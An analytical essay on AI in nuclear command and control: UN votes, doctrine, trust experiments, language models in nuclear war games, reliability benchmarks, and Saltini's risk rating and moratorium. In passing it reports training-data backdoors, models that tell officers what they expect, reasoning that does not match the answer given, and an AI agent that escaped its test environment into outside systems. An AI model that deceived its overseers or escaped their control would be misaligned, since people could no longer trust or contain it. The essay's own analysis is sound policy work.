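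The five did not line up this way in two other votes on the same day. The General Assembly adopted a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5. The United States and Russia opposed it, but the United Nations account does not list Britain, France or China among those that voted against it or abstained. On a resolution about autonomous weapons, the United States and Russia again voted no and China abstained. Britain and France therefore seem to object specifically to a UN text on their nuclear command, whereas the United States and Russia also object to UN texts on other military uses of AI.

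The United States supported a resolution on military AI in 2024, according to the Arms Control Association, but in 2025 its diplomats warned that a similar one could lead to a "global governance regime" with central control over the technology. They also called any attempt to settle AI's future through the UN "a gross violation of national sovereignty", as Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6* reports. These remarks were about the broader resolution, so they are only indirect evidence of why the United States opposed the nuclear one.

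Countries without nuclear weapons have continued to press the nuclear powers. At a conference in early December 2026, the 75 states that have ratified the treaty banning nuclear weapons called for human control over these weapons because of the risks of AI, according to Periódico Zócalo's *Piden 75 países mantener bajo control humano las armas nucleares*. The nuclear powers did not attend.

### Six minutes to choose

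An invented example shows how little the promises may require. A program combines satellite and ground radar readings and rates a nuclear attack as 91 per cent likely. It ranks three responses: strike the bases the missiles seem to be coming from, strike a wider set of military targets, or wait. Duty officers confirm that the equipment is working and pass on the assessment. The leader receives it with six minutes left and chooses the first option. The crews verify the order and turn their keys.

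A person made the decision, as Biden and Xi promised. An elected leader kept political control, and the officers could have switched the program off. It is harder to judge whether the 2022 promise was kept. Officers were involved in informing the leader because they handled the assessment, but they checked only the equipment. A strict reader might say that they did not control the information, though a government defending its system would presumably disagree.

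The leader, meanwhile, had very little to judge with. Suppose the program takes a weighted average, giving the satellites nine-tenths of the weight and the radars one-tenth. If both indicate about a 91 per cent chance of an attack, the result is about 91 per cent. If the satellites indicate 99 per cent and the radars only 20, the result is 0.9 × 99 + 0.1 × 20, which is also about 91. The leader sees the same number in both cases, but in the second the radars have detected almost nothing, and a careful officer would want to know why before anyone fired. Real software would combine the readings in a more complicated way, but any single score can hide a disagreement between sensors.

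The program's list of replies also limits the leader. It leaves out a call to the other government and a partial alert, and it puts a nuclear strike at the top. The leader can ask for other options, but six minutes is little time to think of one and have the staff work out the details.

Saltini writes that real human control may become unrealistic if an AI system has more information than the people overseeing it or works too fast for them to step in. Both conditions hold here. The leader can refuse to act, but everything that might justify a refusal has passed through the program. In her tabletop exercises, players tended to trust the AI's advice when it matched what they already believed. So the leader's own contribution may be a belief about the adversary formed long before the alarm. That belief could avert a disaster if it is sound, but it could cause one if the leader already expects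 an attack.

Diplomats have argued about the same problem in talks on autonomous weapons. According to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), some governments want "meaningful human control", which implies that a person keeps analysing and deciding throughout. Others think the degree of human involvement should depend on how and where the weapon operates. In 2025 most of the governments in the talks endorsed a compromise, "context-appropriate human control and judgment", partly because they consider control and judgment separate functions.

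They still disagreed about whether the law already requires both, and the United States argued that it does not. The talks do not cover nuclear command, but the distinction between control and judgment is useful there. In the example, the leader has complete control over the launch but hardly any basis for judgment.

This compromise on autonomous weapons took more than a decade of talks and is still not a definition. The UN resolution on nuclear command does not define its terms either. RSIS's list of open questions includes what human control means and what would qualify as oversight.

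Some practical changes would help the leader decide. The display could show the satellite and radar readings separately. Staff could prepare the list of replies in advance and always include waiting as an option. Participants in the ELN exercises wanted separate early-warning systems that do not all depend on the same AI data, so that one could check another. These measures seem more useful than another promise to keep a human in the loop, because outside experts could at least ask a government whether it has adopted them. But none of them would help much if the leader had only a few seconds to read the result.

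### Doctrine and the demand for AI

Nuclear doctrine partly determines how long a leader has to decide, and Saltini treats it as a major influence on what each state will want from AI. Of the five, only China has an unconditional policy of no first use, a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in reply to a nuclear attack. She expects a state with this policy to favour AI for early warning, rapid response and precise delivery, because it has to detect an attack, respond and hit its targets. The other four might use nuclear weapons first in some circumstances. She expects them to favour early warning too, to spot threats in time for a possible limited strike, and software that speeds up decisions.

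Both kinds of state therefore want AI for early warning, and the pledge does little to distinguish them. Her other predictions do not fit her own table much better. She predicts that precise delivery will appeal to a state that only retaliates, yet American and Chinese sources both want better targeting. She predicts that faster decision support will appeal to states that might strike first, but Chinese experts want it too. The prediction about precision also looks doubtful in itself, because accuracy matters most to an attacker trying to destroy missiles in their silos. A state that wants only to retaliate can threaten cities with less accurate weapons, and its main need is for some of them to survive.

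A more useful distinction is whether a state might fire before incoming missiles land. The United States and Russia keep that option, and the Pentagon believes China is building the sensors for it, despite China's no-first-use pledge. France plans to retaliate after an attack, and Britain always keeps at least one missile submarine hidden at sea, so its prime minister does not have to rush. By this measure, China belongs with the two largest nuclear powers, and the leaders of all three could face the six-minute choice. A British or French leader who received the same faulty assessment could wait to see whether any missiles landed.

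Saltini notes that launch on warning would conflict with China's assumed practice of storing warheads apart from missiles in peacetime. She could have given the policy more weight, because it explains the demand for speed better than the pledge does. It also suggests a remedy that doesn't involve software, since a government that stopped planning to launch on warning would have much less need for a machine that saves minutes.

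The structure of a country's forces also matters. Britain depends on reaching a submarine at sea, so Saltini reasonably expects interest in AI for secure communications, though she found no official British source for it. Russia regards an attack on its nuclear command as possible grounds for using nuclear weapons, and from this she infers that it will care especially about keeping its communications working after an attack, so that distant regions do not react separately. This prediction is more specific than the one about early warning, and Russian engineers' interest in getting orders through under attack supports it.

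The doctrines have changed somewhat since Saltini wrote, most of all in Russia, where Vladimir Putin approved a new version in November 2024. The doctrine she described allowed nuclear use in response to a conventional attack only if the attack threatened the existence of the state. The new threshold is a critical threat to the sovereignty or territorial integrity of Russia or Belarus. The conditions for nuclear use now also include reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, cruise missiles or drones that cross the Russian border. The previous version's clause on launch warnings covered only ballistic missiles.

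This second change makes early warning harder. A ballistic missile follows a fairly predictable path, but drones and cruise missiles can fly low, change course and resemble ordinary aircraft on radar. Operators who must sort hundreds of them have more reason to want AI, and a classification error could matter more than before. But the clause does not make a nuclear reply automatic. Ukraine has sent large numbers of drones across the border since then, and Russia has not used nuclear weapons.

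The other changes have less to do with AI. China repeated its no-first-use pledge in its November 2025 white paper on arms control. Britain announced in June 2025 that it would buy F-35A aircraft and join NATO's nuclear mission, in which allied aircraft can carry American bombs. It will then no longer rely on submarines alone. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that France would increase its stock of warheads. Neither change gives British or French leaders an obvious reason to fire before an attack lands. The latest US Nuclear Posture Review is still the one from 2022.

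### Openness, industry and ethics

Saltini describes the United States as historically more open about its military and nuclear strategy than the other four states, especially Russia and China. She cites the Pentagon's January 2023 directive on autonomous weapons as an example.

The difference is real, but it affects every other comparison in the study. The lack of official Russian sources in the table could mean that Russia has little interest in AI for nuclear command or that it publishes less.

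The study compares ties to industry in the United States, China and Russia, but not in Britain or France. The United States and China both want to use their large computer industries for defence. China goes further with its policy of military-civil fusion, under which the Communist Party can direct technology towards both civilian and military ends. In Russia the state controls military development and can keep funding it, but sanctions and the departure of skilled people have weakened the commercial AI sector. It is unclear how much this affects nuclear command, because a government with a strong AI industry could still decide to keep that industry's products out.

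The states differ on ethics mostly in what their governments say in public. American, British and French officials have published principles for military AI, while Russian writers give ethics less attention. China officially stresses peaceful uses, and its scholars discuss ethics, but Saltini finds it unclear how they would apply this to military decisions. She writes that accusations of unethical use are "rampant" between the states, but she quotes only a British one.

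The published principles mostly concern conventional weapons and the armed forces in general, so they give little guidance on early warning. Britain has adopted a rule that a named person must answer for each system. This would identify who was responsible for a false alarm, but it would not give that person more time to recognise one.

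## Are modern AI models reliable enough for this use?

The five governments' promises still allow software to inform leaders in a nuclear crisis, so it matters how often that software is wrong. Experts disagreed about this when Saltini published her report in 2023. Some thought deep learning was too unpredictable for safety-critical work, while others expected it to bring strategic benefits along with substantial risks. The models they were discussing have since been replaced by ones that make far fewer mistakes but still fail some questions that most people find easy. Researchers have also tested language models in fictional nuclear crises, with worrying results.

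### The case for and the case against

The case for advanced AI starts with human weaknesses. Officers get tired, see what they expect to see and can read only so much data at once. Saltini reports the argument that human thinking may be too slow for hypersonic weapons, which are very fast and can manoeuvre. If software could give leaders earlier and more accurate information, they would guess less and have more time to look for a way to resolve the crisis.

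Supporters can also cite the American warship USS Vincennes, which shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988. According to *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026), the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. The system was not a modern neural network, so the case is weak evidence about deep learning, but it does show that human control can cause a catastrophe as well as prevent one.

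Shanahan makes the strongest recent case against relying on current models. He wrote in September 2025 that even the most advanced language models were "too brittle, skewed, and opaque" for intelligence analysis that supports nuclear decisions. He worries especially about errors that spread between connected systems. Suppose one model labels vehicles in satellite pictures, a second counts them and a third estimates whether an attack is near. If the first mistakes fuel lorries for missile launchers, the second model's count will wrongly show a build-up and the third model's estimate will rise, even though both are working correctly. The officer who reads the final assessment doesn't see the original picture.

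Shanahan also holds that nuclear operations demand absolute accuracy. Taken literally, that standard would rule out human officers too. A fairer test is whether officers make fewer serious mistakes with the software than without it. The software should also have to outperform other ways of getting the same benefit. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists' 2025 roundtable noted that leaders can gain time to decide by other means, including changing doctrine. They knew of no agreed American metrics for this comparison.

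The roundtable's participants were most comfortable with AI where real data is plentiful and people have time to check the output, such as in predicting when equipment will need maintenance. They worried most about planning, targeting and decision support. This distinction seems more useful than asking whether AI belongs in NC3 at all. It also exposes a weakness in the supporters' best argument, speed, because speed matters most when people have the least time to check the output.

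### How a model could fail

Saltini's technical worries are confident false outputs, opacity, cyberattack and misalignment. Confident false outputs, or "hallucinations", follow from how the models work. A language model can write fluent text with or without evidence for it. An image network whose only labels are "missile" and "aircraft" has to divide its score between the two, even when the sensor has picked up something else, and may report "missile" with 98 per cent confidence. An officer who uses that figure to decide which alarms to double-check will skip this false one.

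Opacity makes such an error harder to catch. Saltini writes that AI predictions in a strategic decision system would be neither accountable nor verifiable. That is slightly overstated, because an officer can still check a network's answer against data from another sensor if one is available.

An attacker could exploit the same opacity. A defender can look for altered code in ordinary software, but tampering with a network's training data may leave no trace inside the network except slightly different weights. The network could behave normally until a particular pattern appears in its input. Participants in the roundtable also said that hackers could get past the safeguards of supposedly secure models almost instantly.

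Saltini uses "misalignment" to mean that a model may not follow human values or may be hard to control. Ordinary training can cause this. Suppose that trainers reward a warning model whenever experienced officers approve of its assessments. The model may learn to report what officers expect, which is usually true in peacetime. In a crisis, when officers expect an attack, it would report that one was coming whether or not it was.

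Data on nuclear crises is also scarce, which, as Saltini points out, would force developers to rely on synthetic data, meaning examples that people or computers have made up. This could work fairly well for some tasks. Engineers know the physics of a rocket's flight and can compare a simulation with real test launches. They have no comparable way to check a simulation of a frightened government's decisions, so it would mostly reflect its designers' theories. If the designers wrongly assume that a state always moves its launchers before attacking, the model will learn the same error, and tests that use data from the same simulator won't reveal it.

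### What the exercises found

Saltini used the ELN's two tabletop exercises to make five observations about how people behave around such systems. AI can give leaders more information than they can easily use, and many players preferred traditional systems even for analysing data. People trust advice that matches their beliefs, so a leader inclined towards escalation could find an aggressive recommendation easier to accept. Younger players tended to trust the AI's outputs more than older players did. Participants often asked for the logic behind those outputs, partly because people may learn only after a crisis whether a system was reliable. They also wanted independent warning systems.

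These observations are plausible, but Saltini reports neither the number of participants nor any measured effects. She does not say how many players counted as "younger" or how much more they trusted the AI. If there were only a few younger players, one enthusiast could account for the whole finding. It is also unclear how the preference for traditional systems fits with the trust in AI. Perhaps some players preferred traditional systems while others trusted the AI, or the same players did both at different moments.

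A larger gap is that none of the five observations describes how believing an adversary had AI in its NC3 affected players' decisions, although the exercises were about that belief. All five are about how players handled AI information and advice. *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) cites survey experiments by Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz, which suggest that a nuclear threat may be more believable if an automated system is behind it, because fewer people could stop it. If so, the belief could make players more cautious, as the French general Pierre Réal feared, or it could tempt their adversary to automate.

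The Institute for Security and Technology ran a bigger exercise in Washington in April 2025, with more than 60 officials, technical experts and members of civil society. Its script, published as *AI, NC3, and Strategic Stability* (2025), describes four imaginary worlds with different amounts of AI in NC3 and different levels of international agreement. Groups discussed what each world would mean for strategic warning, decision support and "adaptive targeting", in which AI helps revise target lists as conditions change.

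This exercise has better questions than the ELN's but no better measurements, because the institute published the scenarios and discussion questions without results. Three of the four scenarios already include near-disasters caused by AI, so participants' concern about them would prove little. The exercise was also not fully independent of the ELN study, since Saltini was one of the institute's advisers.

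In *Bridging the Policy, Military, and Technology Fields* (2025), Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, said the institute had found NC3 operators reluctant to adopt powerful new tools because they distrusted the data. His remark is the most useful evidence from the event, and it fits the ELN players' return to traditional systems. He still expected AI to "seep into" many nuclear command systems over time, so the operators' doubts may not keep it out.

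### How soldiers respond to a machine's advice

Two experiments give firmer evidence about trust. In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. The cadets looked at pictures of aircraft for a few seconds and decided from the wings and tail whether each one was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, sometimes wrong, from what they believed was an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers also told them whether the adviser had been extensively tested or was still in training. They compared the cadets with 702 people of about the same age from nine countries who had done the same task in 2022.

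The cadets changed their answer after 14 per cent of recommendations, and the public after 23 per cent. The cadets changed it nearly twice as often when the adviser was well tested, while the public hardly distinguished between tested and untested advisers. It made little difference to the cadets whether the advice came from an AI or a person.

Kahn and colleagues think military education may explain the results. A simpler explanation is that the cadets were better at the task. They got 77 per cent of the practice pictures right, while the public got 52 per cent, barely better than guessing, and so had good reason to take advice. The cadets' attention to testing is harder to explain by skill and is probably the more important result.

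Saltini suggests that younger people trust AI more than older people because they are more familiar with technology. The experiment casts doubt on that explanation, because the cadets knew more about AI than the public and had used it more, yet were less likely to change their answers. Everyone in the experiment was young, so it cannot show whether trust in AI differs by age.

The second experiment found too little trust in AI. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), a study in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, tested a close replica of a real AI system for choosing military targets on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. Its abstract, reproduced by the security writer Bruce Schneier in *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of "algorithmic aversion", especially when a strike would cause high collateral damage. Adding explanations to the system reduced the aversion and made people evaluate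 its recommendations more thoughtfully.

This supports the ELN players who wanted to understand the AI's logic, but Kahn and colleagues warn that very simple or very demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. Neither experiment reproduced the workload of a war, and an officer with a hundred recommendations to review may behave quite differently from a volunteer with ten. An essay for the Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats the effect of these systems on human judgement separately from their effect on the scale and speed of attacks.

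If people do become more wary of machines as the stakes rise, their wariness should help when a nuclear warning system reports an attack that is not happening. But if the system correctly reports that an alarm is false, a wary officer may repeat the mistake of the Vincennes crew. So besides being trained to be sceptical, officers need to know the kinds of case in which their system tends to fail.

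### Language models in invented nuclear crises

Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had three language models (GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash) play the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides simultaneously chose an action from a list ranging from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war. At least one side made nuclear threats or gestures in every game. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 per cent of its games, Gemini in 79 per cent and GPT-5.2 in 64 per cent. A model deliberately chose all-out nuclear war only once. No model chose any of the list's eight forms of concession or surrender, even when it was losing badly.

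GPT-5.2 behaved differently when games had a deadline. Without one, it used tactical nuclear weapons 17 per cent of the time and lost every game. With one, it used them in every game and won three-quarters.

The high rates of nuclear use are weak evidence of how these models would advise a president, because the models were playing to win, in roles that Payne wrote, and no human players faced the same scenarios. Payne also acknowledges that the games with deadlines had different stories, so the deadline may not explain the whole change. The change still matters to anyone who has to approve such a model. A nuclear decision is likely to have a deadline, and a tester who had seen only the open-ended games would have called GPT-5.2 cautious, perhaps too cautious.

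In a much larger study, *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked eight models for recommendations instead of staging games. They gave each model 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varying the country it was advising and some of the wording. They asked every model each question five times, which produced about 380,000 answers. About half of the scenarios were crises in which the model had to choose between no escalation, conventional threats or force, and nuclear threats or use.

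On these crisis questions, a model gave the same answer all five times in only 43 per cent of cases. In 24 per cent, it recommended a nuclear option on some tries and a non-nuclear one on others. Every model chose nuclear use in under 2 per cent of answers, but threats were much more common. The models chose a nuclear threat or nuclear use in 31 per cent of answers when advising North Korea and in 10 per cent when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues note that some of this gap may reflect real differences in doctrine.

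Some of the inconsistency arises because the researchers ran the models at a setting that adds randomness to the choice of words. A less random setting would probably make the answers more uniform, but it would not make them more sensible. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the most consistent of the eight models in these crises and also recommended nuclear use most often.

A busy analyst who asks a model once gets a single confident recommendation and can't tell whether a second try would have produced a different one. Five human advisers might disagree just as much, and the study has no human answers for comparison, but a president who asks all five hears the disagreement.

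### Reliability in late 2026

Most of the models in these two studies already have successors. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, November 2026), a benchmark from Google researchers, provides the best recent measure of reliability. It contains 544 questions that most people can answer without special knowledge, such as counting the mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants. The researchers asked 18 models each question six times, then estimated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly on four tries each, for sixteen correct answers out of sixteen.

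| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all sixteen |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 96.8% | 85.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 63.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 68.7% | 18.6% |

Claude Opus 5.5 looks only slightly worse than GPT-6.2 Astra on a single try, but far worse when it has to be right every time. A warning system also has to be right every time, so the second column is more relevant.

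Reliability is improving quickly. Claude Fable 5.1 scored 49.7 per cent on the stricter measure, and its successor scored 24 points higher. Saltini wrote in 2023 that the reliability risks of these models increase as they evolve, but on this test they have decreased. She could still be right about the overall danger, because people will give better models more important work.

The scores also understate how well the models do in ordinary use, since the researchers kept only questions that some earlier model had got wrong. People working alone with pen and paper correctly answered 90.8 per cent of the questions they tried, even though the researchers had removed those that fewer than three out of four people could solve. The best models now make fewer mistakes than a typical person on this kind of task, which strengthens the case made by supporters of AI.

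Models and people tend to fail at different things. Errors in reading images made up 73 per cent of the models' wrong answers, most often because a model misjudged a position or direction or miscounted objects. People did best on images and worse on logic and arithmetic. More computing time does not help models much with images. When the researchers raised Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from low to high, its stricter score rose by 42 points on mathematical tasks but by only 3 on images. The test used pictures of mugs rather than satellite photographs, and a specialised system might do better. Still, the result suggests that a person should check the photograph when a general model reports missile launchers in it.

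Asking the best model again is a poor way to catch its mistakes. GPT-6.2 Astra's answers are right 97.8 per cent of the time, so if its errors were random, it would have about a 70 per cent chance of getting a question right on all sixteen tries. The actual figure is 92 per cent because its errors cluster on a few questions. It gets about 2 per cent of all questions wrong almost every time, so a second try would usually repeat the error and make the wrong answer look more certain.

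Two AI models from different companies may not be independent enough to check each other. In one group of spatial puzzles, 15 of the 18 models failed the same variant, although they mostly solved the other three. The ELN players were right to want independent warning sources, but a different kind of sensor or a human analyst would be a better check than a second model.

Interpretability seems to have improved less than accuracy. Many current models write out reasoning that an officer can read before they answer, but this text is not a dependable account of what produced the answer. Kelly and colleagues found 42 responses that worked out the correct result step by step and then gave a different one. In one of Payne's games, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote that it "may be under-weighing the risks" of escalation and threatened strategic nuclear strikes on the same turn. Kelly and colleagues had another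 model read the wrong answers in their benchmark and label the likely causes. This was a sensible way to sort thousands of errors, but it did not examine the networks that produced them.

A government that had no way to inspect the network itself would have to rely on testing. To be 95 per cent sure that a model misjudges fewer than one in 10,000 warnings, it would need to see the model handle about 30,000 varied and realistic test cases without a mistake. That is a modest standard, since a system that made a thousand judgements a day could meet it and still be wrong every couple of weeks. A military could collect that many real cases for routine radar tracks, but there are none for nuclear attacks. Those test cases would have to come from a simulator, and the results would be only as reliable as the simulator's assumptions.

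## The risk rating and the proposed moratorium

Saltini's report offers governments two tools for deciding whether to install an AI model that they can't properly test for nuclear use. The first is a scheme for rating the risk of a particular AI system in a particular nuclear role. The second is a moratorium under which the five nuclear-weapon states would jointly keep the riskiest systems out of NC3 for now. The rating works fairly well as a checklist but can't settle disputed cases. This also weakens the moratorium, because Saltini meant the rating to define which systems are covered. There is no public sign that any state has adopted the moratorium, and Saltini has since criticised rules of this kind.

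### How the rating works

Saltini separates the risk in the technology from the risk in the way people use it. Technological risk has five parts:

- Transparency is how far people can understand how a model reached its output.
- Generalisability is the range of tasks and subjects the model can handle.
- Performance is how well it does those tasks, as measured by benchmarks.
- Scalability is how much it improves with more data, more computing power or a larger network.
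- Reliability covers confident false outputs, weakness to cyberattack and misalignment.

Integration risk has two parts, the impact of a failure and the system's autonomy. Saltini gives examples for four levels of impact.

| Impact | Examples |
| --- | --- |
| Low | Monitoring the health of systems, choosing communication paths, training |
| Moderate | Analysing sensor data, cyber defence, logistics |
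| High | Suggesting courses of action in a crisis, identifying launch preparations, identifying targets |
| Very high | Autonomous retaliation |

Autonomy has three levels. Light automation covers a single task. A semi-autonomous system does more by itself but leaves the crucial decisions to people, and a fully autonomous one decides and acts without them.

Performance is an odd item to list among the risks, since a warning model that makes fewer mistakes should be safer. Saltini says that larger and more capable models bring new risks, which she ties to their opacity and unreliability. But opacity and unreliability already have their own headings, so a rater who also marked a model down for performing well would be counting the same problem twice. Another rater could reasonably count a high benchmark score in the model's favour, and Saltini does not say which approach is right.

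### Three cases

Suppose a government wants a large language model to propose options to its leaders in a crisis. The model is opaque, versatile and improves with scale, but it can invent facts and an attacker could tamper with it. Suggesting courses of action in a crisis is on the high-impact list, and the system is semi-autonomous because people still choose among the options. A careful rater would probably not call this system low-risk, though one could argue that the automation is light because drafting options is a single task.

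A small neural network that routes messages is hard to rate. It does one job, engineers can test it by cutting links in a simulated network, and failures often show up quickly because messages don't arrive. Saltini rates this use as low impact and gives it as an example of a role in which opacity matters less. But the network would probably need full autonomy, because nobody can approve every routing choice as it happens. It would therefore get the lowest rating for impact and the highest for autonomy, and the scheme has no rule for combining them. A rater might also question the low impact rating, since a delay that does little harm to a maintenance report could be catastrophic for an order to call off a launch.

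The third system is an image classifier that labels vehicles in satellite pictures. Two raters both read the list correctly but rate the system's impact differently. One rates it moderate because the system analyses sensor data. The other rates it high because the vehicles are missile launchers and the system's whole purpose is to spot launch preparations.

Saltini's own view supports the stricter rater, because she writes that opaque vision models prone to false outputs would be high-risk in satellite image analysis. The two entries may be hard to separate in practice, even if labelling vehicles counts as analysis and concluding that a launch is near counts as identification, because the first may lead almost automatically to the second. For example, an officer who sees from the classifier's output that twenty launchers have left their garages overnight could become alarmed without any further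 software.

A bigger gap is that the list has no entry for detecting a missile already in flight, the task in which a mistake could most directly trigger a nuclear response. The nearest entry, sensor data analysis, is rated moderate impact, the same as logistics.

Saltini's July 2023 commentary, in which she first proposed the moratorium, opens with this kind of failure. She imagines a war over Taiwan in 2029, during which an American deep learning system with a perfect record reports a barrage of Chinese submarine-launched missiles. A human operator assesses the warning but has no time for further checks, and the United States decides to strike back, although the warning is false. Under the rating she published four months later, that system could count as moderate-impact, and a halt limited to the most dangerous functions might not cover it. This is probably an oversight, and she could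 fix it by adding early warning to the high-impact list.

### Adding up the scores

Saltini presents the framework as a starting point that others could develop into a scoring system. It currently has no weights, scores or threshold, so the result depends on how the rater combines the parts. The scores below are invented, and run from 1 to 4 for technological risk and impact and from 1 to 3 for autonomy.

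| System | Technology | Impact | Autonomy | Multiplied | Added |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Language model proposing options | 4 | 3 | 2 | 24 | 9 |
| Routing model | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 | 6 |
| Image classifier, lenient rater | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 | 6 |
| Image classifier, strict rater | 3 | 3 | 2 | 18 | 8 |
| Rule-based system that retaliates by itself | 1 | 4 | 3 | 12 | 8 |

The two raters scored the image classifier one step apart on both impact and autonomy. If they multiply their scores, the strict rater's total is three times the lenient rater's, and with a limit of 15, the strict rater would ban the classifier while the lenient one would allow it. If they add their scores instead, the totals are much closer, at 8 and 6.

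The last row shows a more serious problem. A program that launches nuclear weapons by itself gets a lower total risk score than a language model that drafts options, whichever method the rater uses, because simple rule-based software is transparent and does only one thing. That ranking is unacceptable. Different weights could reverse it, but it would be safer to prohibit some functions regardless of the technology and use the rating only for the rest.

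The scheme is still better than asking whether AI belongs in NC3, because officials have to consider the model and its role together. It would quickly distinguish the crisis adviser from a program that monitors equipment. But two governments that wanted different answers about the image classifier could each get their own while applying the scheme honestly.

### What the moratorium would cover

Saltini asks the five nuclear-weapon states to stop integrating the most advanced deep learning models, especially large language models and other foundation models, into the areas of NC3 where integration is riskiest. A foundation model is a large model, trained on a massive dataset, that developers can adapt to many tasks. In the report's next paragraph, however, she writes more broadly of keeping such models out of "NC3 systems".

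The July version was wider, covering neural networks in general and ideally involving all nine nuclear-armed states, including India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan. Saltini expected getting all nine to join to be difficult because some were already reluctant to discuss arms control, so she proposed that the five nuclear-weapon states at least start talks.

Both versions would stop the language model that proposes options. If governments considered their functions critical, the July version might also stop the routing model and the image classifier, since both are neural networks. The November version would almost certainly allow the routing model. It might allow the classifier too, because a specialised vision model needn't be a foundation model. The November version is narrower and easier to defend, but it could leave out the vision models that Saltini warns about in the same report.

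Saltini published two different end points for the proposed moratorium in the same month. In the report, it lasts until the models "become entirely interpretable" and their technological risks are solved. On the web page summarising the report, it lasts until governments develop and agree on a comprehensive risk framework.

Under the report's condition, the halt would last until the models were fully interpretable. Saltini does not define full interpretability or propose a test for it, so a government that wanted the halt to continue could always say that the models did not yet qualify. In practice this would be close to a permanent ban. The summary page's condition depends instead on governments agreeing to a framework. They could meet it by signing a weak one while the models stayed as opaque as before, or one government could prolong the halt indefinitely by refusing to sign.

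The summary page's version is also somewhat circular. The halt applies to high-risk models and ends once governments agree on a risk rating, but they need that rating to know exactly which models are high-risk.

They could avoid this by starting with a crude rule, such as no language models in any system that reports an attack or proposes a response, and replacing it with finer rules later. This is probably the most sensible version of the proposal, and it is close to the one Saltini described in Vienna in March 2024. According to VCDNP, she called for a halt to AI in critical NC3 functions until states had agreed on a framework and rigorously evaluated it.

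Saltini cites the moratorium on nuclear testing that the United States began in 1992 as a precedent. It gave American officials time to reconsider their practices and led to more work on computer simulations and on experiments without a nuclear explosion. This made it easier for the United States to support the treaty banning nuclear tests. The comparison is useful in one respect, because a country under an AI moratorium would also have substitutes. It could keep its rule-based software and continue testing newer models outside NC3.

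### Objections and replies

The comparison with nuclear testing is weakest on verification. Seismometers in other countries can record a nuclear explosion, but a technician can copy a language model onto a secret network without leaving any trace abroad. To verify a moratorium, inspectors would need access to the systems that nuclear-armed states guard most closely.

Saltini's report treats verification as one of the subjects governments could discuss during the pause. A better answer to the verification problem is that governments can have good reasons to keep a promise nobody can check, because an unreliable warning model endangers the state that installs it. This holds only while governments distrust the models. If one of them came to believe its software was good enough, it would have an interest in breaking the promise, and the others might never know.

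Another difficulty is defining where NC3 ends. Shanahan wants governments to examine all the ordinary military platforms, sensors, intelligence systems and networks around it, including the computer vision models in Project Maven, a Pentagon AI programme. A moratorium limited to NC3 would not cover these systems.

Widening the halt to all of these systems would make agreement much less likely, because it would then restrict AI in conventional war. A more modest option is to control what crosses the boundary. Nikita Gryazin argues in the European Leadership Network's *Beyond the Rome Declaration* (2026) that decision-makers must at least know when AI has produced an assessment and be able to challenge it. He also wants layers of "firebreaks" to stop AI tools from reaching data or functions outside their authorised role, citing a recent case in which an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment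 and got into outside systems. Labelling AI assessments and adding firebreaks seem easier than banning every model that might influence a briefing, though a label can get lost when one officer summarises another's report.

In a later policy brief for the European Leadership Network, published in February 2025, Saltini wrote that no current technique could make large, complex models interpretable without some loss of performance. If that trade-off is permanent, the best models will never meet the report's condition for ending the moratorium, however accurate they become.

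One could reply that this result would be acceptable, because nuclear planners could use smaller, more transparent models and give up some performance. Under a softer alternative in Saltini's July commentary, "substantial improvements" in interpretability and reliability would be enough to end the halt.

Since accuracy has improved faster than interpretability, the two conditions could now lead to different decisions about the same model. A supporter of AI would argue that it makes no sense to exclude software that makes fewer mistakes than the officers it would assist. That argument is fairly strong for equipment maintenance but weak for early warning, where nobody can measure the error rate on real attacks.

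Interpretability would not be enough. Cold War warning software produced false alarms even though engineers could trace its rules. An explanation also has to be short enough for an officer to read and check before any missiles land.

The hardest objection to a moratorium to answer may be that governments fear falling behind. Saltini anticipated this in July 2023 and replied that the pursuit of an advantage was already speeding up military AI and could lead states to deploy it too soon. That is a good reason to want a moratorium, but it doesn't assure a worried government that its rivals will stop. Officials who expect a greater advantage from AI will also be more afraid of being the only ones to hold back.

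The narrow scope of the November version helps a little, because a state could still use advanced AI in logistics, cyber defence and most of its conventional forces. But the uses it gave up would include crisis advice and target identification, which some commanders most want to speed up.

At the Vienna event, some participants objected that mapping risks gives only a snapshot. Saltini replied that the metrics allow detailed analysis of current and future uses of any AI technology. She is right that the headings could outlast today's models, but the results could not, because retraining a model may change its errors, and an attacker may find a weakness unknown at the time of scoring. A rating would therefore have to apply to one version of a model in one role and expire when either changed. Armed forces often keep equipment for decades, so the rating would have to be repeated many times,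 and Saltini doesn't say who would do this.

### A risk limit instead of a ban

By December 2024 Saltini was arguing for a different kind of rule. In *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, a War on the Rocks article, Saltini and Pan (2024) criticised "prescriptive commitments", which specify what states must or must not install. Their examples were keeping a human in the loop and excluding certain kinds of frontier AI. The moratorium proposed in November 2023 seems to be of the second kind, although they did not name it. They argued that prescriptive commitments don't adapt to new technology, create a false sense of security and may not bring the risk of accidental nuclear use below any particular level.

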